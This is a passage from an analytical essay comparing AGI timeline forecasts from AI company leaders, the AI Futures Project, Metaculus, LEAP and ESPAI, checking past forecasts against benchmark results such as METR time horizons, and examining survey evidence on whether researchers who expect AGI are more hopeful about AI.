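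Kokotajlo made both changes in early 2026. New models had kept up the fast trend that began in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut the required horizon from three years to one. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The simplified version gives a later date because it leaves out AI speeding up its own development, which the full model includes.

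His colleague Eli Lifland moved his estimate from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both men had pushed their dates later during 2025, and Lifland's new date is close to his original one. When *AI 2027* came out, his median for a slightly more capable "superhuman coder" was 2030. Both men's medians for TED-AI are also about a year and a half earlier than before.

The weakest part of this method is the choice of horizon, because nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before a company could do without its engineers. The AI Futures Project conceded in its August 2026 update that perhaps no finite length would be enough, so it added two other ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which it trusts most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AGI companies.

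An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone and d the doubling time in months, then

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median values are a starting uplift of 2 (u), a target uplift of 20 (U) and a doubling time of 5 months (d). The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

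Today's uplift may be the least certain of these numbers. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average estimate of 4. The formula gives spring 2030 with u = 1.04 and autumn 2027 with u = 4. People who disagree this much about how useful coding agents are today would still get dates less than three years apart if they accept the doubling time.

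The August update moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him about the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. I would not give this agreement much weight if the same person picks the inputs for all three methods. The team acknowledges that it may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed its views.

A third member of the team trusts the model less, so he lowered the probabilities he got from it to allow for whatever it leaves out. He cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The team also now assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down, so the August forecasts cover only that scenario.

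### Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, nearly 2,000 forecasts have gone into a question about when the first general AI system will be announced. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio.
- It assembles a complicated model car from the instructions.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject.
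- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

In February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of this by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. The median had been 50 years away in 2020 and fell steeply over the next few years. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later, much as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates did.

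The model car condition makes the test harder than desk work, since robotics lags behind software, but no condition requires a system to work on its own for weeks or have a new scientific idea. A system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Other groups have forecast the same four conditions. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Two groups with good records therefore gave similar odds for dates 18 years apart, though ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and probably accounts for some of the difference.

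### The dates side by side

The table includes the survey results for comparison. Where someone gave only a span of years, it appears under "Range".

| Source | Milestone | Median | Range | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | OpenAI declares AGI internally | None given | By December 2026 | August 2026 |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | None given | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | January 2026 |
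| Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | None given | Early 2027 to early 2028 | January 2025 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher, with human supervision | None given | Target of March 2028 | September 2026 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | None given | Late 2028 to late 2029 | October 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Not stated | Early 2026 |
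| Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Not stated | Early 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2030 | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 | Reported by Ord in 2026 |
| Metaculus | Four conditions, including robotics | 2033 | 25% by 2029 | February 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Beats strong professionals in every desk occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | April–May 2026 |
| ESPAI | Every task, including physical ones, at lower cost | 2047 | 10% by 2027 | 2023 |

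### From 2028 to 2050

Kokotajlo's 2028 date is for coding and LEAP's 2050 date is for all desk work, so the difference in milestones must explain some of the 22-year gap. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI is about 2030, so by his own estimates, going from coding to all desk work adds roughly two years.

Kokotajlo's date and the median LEAP expert's are therefore about 20 years apart for much the same range of work. His standard is higher in one respect, since he compares AI with top experts and LEAP compares it with a 90th-percentile professional. LEAP's question is stricter in other ways, including its price limit and panel vote. LEAP's experts also had to allow for laws, wars and deliberate slowdowns, which the AI Futures Project now leaves out.

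Slowdowns are a realistic possibility. In the December podcast, Altman called for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer after a security incident. But even if all these differences account for five years, which is only a guess, about 15 years of disagreement remain.

LEAP's definition excludes physical work, so physical work explains none of this gap. Including it doesn't consistently lead to later dates either. Metaculus's definition requires a robot that can build a model car, but its forecasters' median is 17 years earlier than LEAP's.

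The calculation gives a very different result with the LEAP experts' own beliefs. Their median forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would reliably do eight-hour software tasks. Kokotajlo's Automated Coder must handle tasks that take about a working year, which is 250 times as long, or eight doublings. At his rate of four months per doubling, that would take less than three years. A LEAP expert who accepted that rate would therefore expect an Automated Coder in about 2033, with AGI another 17 years away.

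Kokotajlo expects AI to take about two years to go from coding to the rest of desk work, while the hypothetical LEAP expert expects it to take 17. Their dates for coding are only about five years apart, so most of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from disagreement about what happens after AI can write all the code.

### What automated coding would speed up

The case for a short step is that AI research is largely done with code. At Davos, Amodei described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next generation, which is better at both. If the loop is fast, successors to the first Automated Coder will soon be able to do jobs that it can't, such as an accountant's.

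The main argument against this is that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. Suppose writing code takes up half of the time in a research project, and AI makes that half 20 times faster. The whole project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/20 = 0.525 of the original time, so research goes only 1.9 times as fast. If writing code takes up 90% of the time, research goes almost seven times as fast. The overall speedup depends mainly on how much of the work AI can't yet accelerate.

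OpenAI has published some evidence on this from its own laboratory. By mid-August 2026, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But very little of their output was high-level planning, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, although they also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures as the tasks hardest to automate take up more of its researchers' time and computing power becomes scarcer. These figures predate any Automated Coder, so they don't establish how fast the loop would run with one.

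Hassabis raised a different bottleneck at Davos. Coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound to find out whether a prediction was right. An AI that learns from checked answers would improve more slowly in fields like chemistry, no matter how quickly it wrote code.

People who share the AI Futures Project's approach also disagree about this. In its August update, the team began accounting for the time needed to retrain a model before better algorithms have any effect, which lowered its estimate of the chance of very fast progress after the Automated Coder. The third forecaster allowed for anything from a few months to more than ten years between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. A LessWrong commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later,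 and added that these views weren't very stable on reflection.

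## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Most AGI forecasts are for dates still in the future, so nobody can yet say whether Kokotajlo's or the LEAP experts' are more accurate. But many of the same people have forecast smaller advances, such as when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem, or the length of the software tasks it could complete by the end of 2026. Several of these forecasts can already be checked, and some predicted faster progress than occurred while others predicted slower progress.

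### Mathematics

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 narrower tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task. Their pooled forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033. The four tasks below include three of those six.

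| Task, without further human help | 50% chance | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model to score better on a benchmark | By 2028 | Almost certainly feasible |
| Study a given question in machine learning and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | Between 2033 and 2047 | Doubtful |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and choose which theorems to prove | Between 2033 and 2047 | Partly done |
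| Solve one of a list of long-unsolved problems in mathematics | After 2047 | Done |

The fine-tuning forecast looks a little too slow. OpenAI's "research intern" already does some tasks that take people days, and fine-tuning a model to raise one score is usually a smaller job.

The forecast for unsolved problems was off by more than twenty years. The survey's examples were the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2023, so a late date was a reasonable guess. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a second (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

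The problem concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's agents proved that a solution can "blow up", meaning that the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The computing cost several million dollars.

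*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code, which passed independent checks the next day. Only three months earlier, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described Claude's failed attempt on the same problem. That attempt still raised the proven share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

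The Riemann proof doesn't strictly meet ESPAI's requirement of a solution "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Navier-Stokes proof comes much closer to meeting it. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, and the agents relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work.

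The task of routinely proving publishable theorems is harder to judge. Quanta Magazine reports that since early summer 2026, language models have helped prove results across many areas of mathematics. But the task also requires AI to decide which theorems are worth proving, and in both famous cases people had posed the question long before.

ChatGPT's launch seems to have done little to change researchers' forecasts about mathematics. Grace and colleagues compared answers from 2022 and 2023 and found that the predicted date for AI to prove publishable theorems moved about a month later, with a margin of error of around seven years either way. In the same comparison, the predicted date for HLMI moved about 12 years earlier.

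The pooled forecast even put the unsolved problem after HLMI, so the group expected machines to outdo people at every task before solving that problem. One explanation is that the whole schedule was about twenty years too slow and HLMI is close. Another is that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check proofs, which lets a model learn from enormous numbers of attempts. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how AI is doing at work that is harder to check.

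### The task horizon

The time horizon, which the AI Futures Project used in its model, is the most closely watched measure of progress on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, so that the chance of success falls as the human time rises. If t is the time a person needs, h the horizon at 50% success and b the steepness of the curve, then

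chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)ᵇ]

When a task's length t equals the model's 50% horizon h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon at 80% success is always shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those numbers imply a b of about 0.8, and the formula then puts GPT-5's chance of completing an eight-hour task at roughly one in four.

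The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. The people METR pays to do the tasks also start each one without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With almost eight months left in the year, this result already exceeded the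 public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

The experts' answer implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings and the survey began 255 days before the end of the year. This was close to the long-run average of about 210 days reported by ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. But he also found that in 2025 the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days. At that rate, the forecast would have been 5.6 hours.

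Specialists made a similar mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed her January forecast of the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would be less than 15. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the estimate literally because the interval was so wide, but by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

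That interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks too long for the best models to complete. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR published new results in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. The 3 hours 6 minutes is therefore best read as a minimum. Several stronger models have come out since May, so AI has almost certainly passed the experts' 3.4 hours.

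Forecasters can trust METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double more than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation he tried. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

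Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in the horizon probably exaggerated AI's progress. This objection doesn't apply to growth in the 50% horizon during 2026, since GPT-5's horizon was already past two hours in 2025.

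### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He never said how to test this, but by January 2026 he had moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027. The earlier of those dates is now close, as is Altman's date for declaring AGI inside OpenAI.

More careful forecasters have also expected progress too soon. ryan_greenblatt thought it plausible that AI would reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than he had thought plausible.

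The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. Commenters on tdo's post pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the actual figure was 75%. One of its projections had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, but the best published figure in April 2026 was 1.5 hours.

But the scenario also forecasts how much AI will speed up AI research, and actual progress may be ahead of that forecast. In early November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged this to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

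Two weeks later, Naam (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by looking at the tasks that OpenAI's staff give to AI. He calculated that, at 80% success, the original *AI 2027* scenario implied a horizon 111 times as long as the one OpenAI observed. A horizon estimated from the same models' benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the observed one.

Some of that gap probably arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher an hour might take a newcomer most of a day. This difference is unlikely to explain a factor of 33, let alone 111. Still, Mowshowitz and Naam can both be right, because an AI that often fails at long tasks could double the pace of research if it does enough short ones.

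### Work that is harder to check

METR's November results give some direct evidence on whether mathematics and coding are special cases, because METR added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still improved at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were clearly below it.

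This result fits Teppo Felin's picture of AI, as a predictor without theories of its own, better than the Navier-Stokes proof does, because designing a good test requires an idea of what one wants to find out. But the improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline" in a year gives little support to the view that the weakness is permanent.

OpenAI's figures for its own research also show quick improvement from a low base. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which the company published in November 2026, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

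Mazeika and colleagues introduced a benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that tests AI on many kinds of real, paid freelance projects and measures how often its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

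At the same speed, the index would reach 90% in roughly September 2027. This projection assumes that success rates follow an S-shaped curve, as they tend to, which becomes a straight line when plotted as log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. On that scale the index rose from −3.66 to −0.35 in a little over a year, and it would take about ten more months to reach 2.20, which corresponds to 90%. But two points can't confirm the shape of a curve, and the projects that AI still fails may be the hardest in the set. Even a 90% rate would not show that AI meets LEAP's definition of AGI, because the index's freelance projects don't cover every desk occupation, as that definition requires.

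Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reported much weaker results the same month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This is why it still looks doubtful that AI can produce the machine-learning paper described in the survey, even though it can run many of the experiments such a paper would need.

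Fable 5.2 can match freelancers on two in five projects and still fail all of Epoch's tasks because the two tests have different standards. A freelance project usually comes with a complete brief, and a satisfied client need not ask whether the work could have been better. Epoch's staff know what their organisation is trying to find out and reject work that misses the point. An 82% average also suggests near misses, and two Claude models performed at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. Epoch's result shows that today's models can't replace its researchers, but not that they are far from doing so.

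### Scoring a forecast of AGI

One event can't prove a probability forecast right or wrong. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. ESPAI's respondents in 2016 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and it did not arrive, so their score is 0.1² = 0.01. Someone who had said 1% would have scored 0.0001, and someone who had said 30%, 0.09. All three did fairly well, and it would take dozens of similar forecasts to tell which of them was the best judge.

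AGI forecasting doesn't have dozens of resolved forecasts to check. Sarma and colleagues list this lack among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

The forecasts that can be judged so far are also a biased sample. By December 2026, a forecast of 2047 can have been proved wrong only if the event came early. The forecast for unsolved problems in mathematics failed this way. ESPAI's respondents also expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house some time between 2033 and 2047, and if that was too early, nobody will know for years. Only forecasts for 2025 or 2026 can already have proved too early. Researchers therefore look too cautious and company leaders too bold partly because of the dates they chose.

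Even so, the LEAP experts' forecast for software tasks was too slow, and they could have done better by looking at the recent trend. That is some reason to make their later dates earlier, though the effect on AGI may be modest. By the rough estimate used earlier, their forecasts implied an Automated Coder in about 2033 and AGI 17 years after that. If they adopted Kokotajlo's date of 2028 for the coder and kept the 17-year gap, their AGI date would move only from 2050 to 2045. To get close to 2030, they would also have to shorten the gap, and the evidence on that comes from tests like METR's and Epoch's, most of which are only weeks old.

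## Are researchers who expect AGI more hopeful about AI?

Most AI researchers are hopeful about AI, and most don't expect AGI soon, so some must be hopeful without expecting AGI soon. It is harder to tell whether researchers who do expect it soon are more hopeful than the rest, because hardly anyone has published how the same researchers' answers about timelines and about optimism are related.

### How many researchers are hopeful

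The largest survey of AI researchers' attitudes comes from University College London (UCL). In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, offering no payment (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About 7.6% started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 71% had a PhD.

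According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% of the respondents thought that AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Fewer than 1% doubted that AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in a 2023 survey. The benefits that researchers picked most often were better access to education (75%), easier jobs (72%), better access to healthcare (57%) and help with housework (55%), and AI could provide much of each without being AGI.

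Two surveys already familiar for their dates, LEAP and ESPAI, also found hopeful majorities. But the three surveys asked different questions.

| Survey | What counts as hopeful | Share hopeful | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, 2024 | AI has more benefits than risks | 54% | Not asked |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 2050 (AGI, if it comes before 2100) |
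| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Same as for LEAP experts | 69.8% | 2047 (AGI, if it comes before 2100) |
| ESPAI, 2023 | If HLMI exists, good long-run outcomes are likelier than bad ones | 68% | 2047 (HLMI) |

Readers are most likely to misunderstand ESPAI's 68%. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". In the formula V = T + p × G, the question covers only G, the extra value of AGI if it arrives, and not the value of lesser AI (T) or the chance of AGI (p). A researcher who thinks HLMI would be a disaster but will never exist counts as a pessimist in ESPAI, and might well be an optimist in the UCL survey.

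LEAP's question is closer to the usual meaning of outcome optimism because it covers everything AI might do over 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about particular effects. Most experts (72.7%) expected AI to make people better at solving problems, but most (68.4%) also expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The public was about as pessimistic about relationships, at 66.7%.

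Researchers are often both hopeful and fearful about AI. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 48% of the net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, separated views of risks from views of benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 20.6% were simply positive. If expecting AGI soon raises both hope and fear, a survey that reports only the balance between them could easily miss the effect.

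The LEAP totals set a minimum for the share of people who were hopeful and gave late dates. Half of the experts gave 2050 or later as their 50% date, and 57.5% were hopeful. Those shares add up to 107.5%, so at least 7.5% of experts must be in both groups. By the same calculation, at least 19.8% of superforecasters were hopeful and gave 2047 or later. Both figures assume that the same panelists answered both questions. The true shares would be this low only if everyone with an earlier date were hopeful. If hope and dates were unrelated, the shares would be about 29% of experts and 35% of superforecasters.

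A survey of the Swedish public allows a similar calculation, with "late" meaning never. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) sorted 1,026 people by whether they expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs, better living standards, mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. Optimists made up 46.7%, people with mixed views 42.2% and sceptics 11.2%. Only 28.4% of respondents thought that AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans. Even if all of them were optimists, at least roughly 18% of the sample, or about two in five optimists, would be hopeful about AI without expecting it ever to reach that level. Members of the public may have given AGI little thought, but the optimism of this group plainly doesn't depend on expecting it.

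### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

The UCL survey is the closest thing to a published comparison of researchers who believe in AGI with those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that AGI "is inevitable", and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The project's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), describes a "sense of technological inevitability" in the field.

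Researchers who expect AGI seem more hopeful about AI than other researchers. Tech Brew reports that they were more likely to see more benefits than risks in AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that they were much more likely to want it developed as quickly as possible.

Despite this link, many researchers who doubt that AGI is inevitable are still hopeful about AI. If 64% of the believers saw net benefits, about 44% of everyone else would have to as well for the overall figure to be 54%. The survey's totals also show that most people who reject AGI are not pessimists. Only 9% of all respondents thought that the risks were greater, so even if all of them were among the 24% who disagreed that AGI is inevitable, they would make up about 38% of that group.

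Many respondents who believed in AGI did not support developing AI as quickly as possible. Across the whole survey, 29% wanted the fastest possible development and about 40% did not. Even if all of the 29% believed in AGI, 43% of the respondents who believed in AGI would still not have supported the fastest development.

The believers were also more worried about the most extreme risks. Respondents could write in the one thing that most worried them about AI, and 3,718 did. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, explains that the team tried software for sorting the answers but ended up coding them by hand, which captured more but left room for subjective judgement. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. The differences between believers and non-believers were these:

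| Main worry | Think AGI is inevitable | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |

People who doubt AGI understandably worry about hype, since they see a lot of money and attention going to something that may never exist. They also have less reason to fear a system they don't expect anyone to build. The believers' greater hope and greater fear would both make sense if believing in AGI makes the stakes seem higher. But even among the believers, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Respondents could name only one, so this figure doesn't measure how many were worried about extinction at all.

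The result for privacy is odd, because privacy has little to do with whether AGI is inevitable. The two groups may therefore differ in other ways, such as where they live or what they work on, and those differences could also explain some of the gap in hope.

The main problem with using these results here is that "inevitable" does not mean "soon". The median LEAP expert, for instance, thinks AGI will probably come this century but doesn't expect it soon. A researcher who expects AGI in 2150 can call it inevitable, while one who gives it a 70% chance by 2031 might not, because a war or a ban could still prevent it.

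O'Donovan and colleagues also deliberately left AGI undefined, so respondents applied their own definitions. Some may have agreed that AGI is "inevitable" because they think nobody can steer technology, which is a political attitude as much as a forecast. The survey also took place before the first reasoning models came out. It is good evidence that researchers who expect AGI eventually are more hopeful than those who don't, but weak evidence about researchers who expect it within five years.

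### Dates and hopes since 2016

If expecting HLMI sooner made researchers more hopeful, their hopes might rise when their forecasts move earlier. Grace and colleagues asked about both HLMI's date and its effects in all three rounds of ESPAI, so changes in the two can be roughly compared.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of an extremely good outcome | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more priority for AI safety research |
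|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 20% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 10% | 5% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year, but the median chance they gave an extremely good outcome fell by half, and many more of them wanted safety to have a higher priority. That median was still 20% in Baobao Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, so most of the fall probably came later. A change in when researchers expected HLMI therefore doesn't explain why they became less hopeful.

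Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for AGI moved 13 years earlier, the biggest change on record. Their median chance of an extremely good outcome stayed at 10%, while the average fell slightly. The average chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

This is some evidence that timeline estimates don't strongly affect optimism in either direction. It isn't conclusive, because ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and could have changed several beliefs at once. It might have raised a researcher's hopes by convincing her that HLMI was closer, then lowered them again by convincing her that companies would race to build it. When people answer in round numbers, a median can also stay at 10% while many of the answers on either side of it change. And most 2023 respondents had not answered in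 2022.

LEAP avoids that last problem by questioning the same panelists again. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 on the scale is a technology of the decade, like credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, and levels 9 and 10 are for even bigger changes.

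| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The average expert gave a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. But about three-quarters of experts stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

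These ratings reflect capability optimism more than outcome optimism. The experts expect slightly bigger effects than the superforecasters do, but a smaller share of them expect the effects to be good (57.5%, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters).

### Groups with earlier dates

Some groups of researchers expect HLMI earlier than others, so we can compare how hopeful they are. Grace and colleagues published median answers for several groups in the 2023 survey. The last column below comes from a separate question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

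| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | On balance bad | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | 15% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Studied in North America | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Work in industry | 12.75% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Work in academia | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Have thought more about it | 15% | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| Have thought less about it | 10% | 30% | 12% | 5% |

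Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave the earliest HLMI dates. They were more hopeful than those who had studied in North America: their median probabilities were higher for both kinds of good outcome and lower for moderately bad outcomes. But their median for extinction was twice as high. This resembles the UCL result, in which believers in AGI were both more hopeful and more fearful.

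Industry researchers were a little more hopeful than academics, but Grace and colleagues report no sign that the two groups expected HLMI at different times. Predicted dates also didn't vary significantly with experience, but 48% of respondents with 20 years or more in their field gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Grace and colleagues regard the effect of seniority as small. Still, in both comparisons, attitudes differed between groups that expected HLMI at about the same time.

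People who had thought more about the subject gave higher chances to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues point out that worry may have led some of them to think about it, so it is unclear what this result means. Their appendix also contains a contradiction. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In another, the median for the same kind of people is 5%, and in the survey as a whole only 38% gave 10% or more. These figures can't all be right, so the extinction question, with medians of 9% and 5%, is the safer guide.

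Some researchers are missing from these comparisons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that conferences on AI ethics are the top venues for that subject, and ESPAI's six venues did not include them. If people who publish there tend to doubt AGI and to be unhappy with where AI is going, leaving them out would make the link between expecting AGI early and being hopeful look weaker than it is in the whole field. Mitchell also suspected that the survey attracted people with less email to answer or a stronger wish to be heard.

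### Wanting AGI soon

Several surveys have asked how fast researchers *want* AI to develop, and it is easy to mistake the answers for forecasts.

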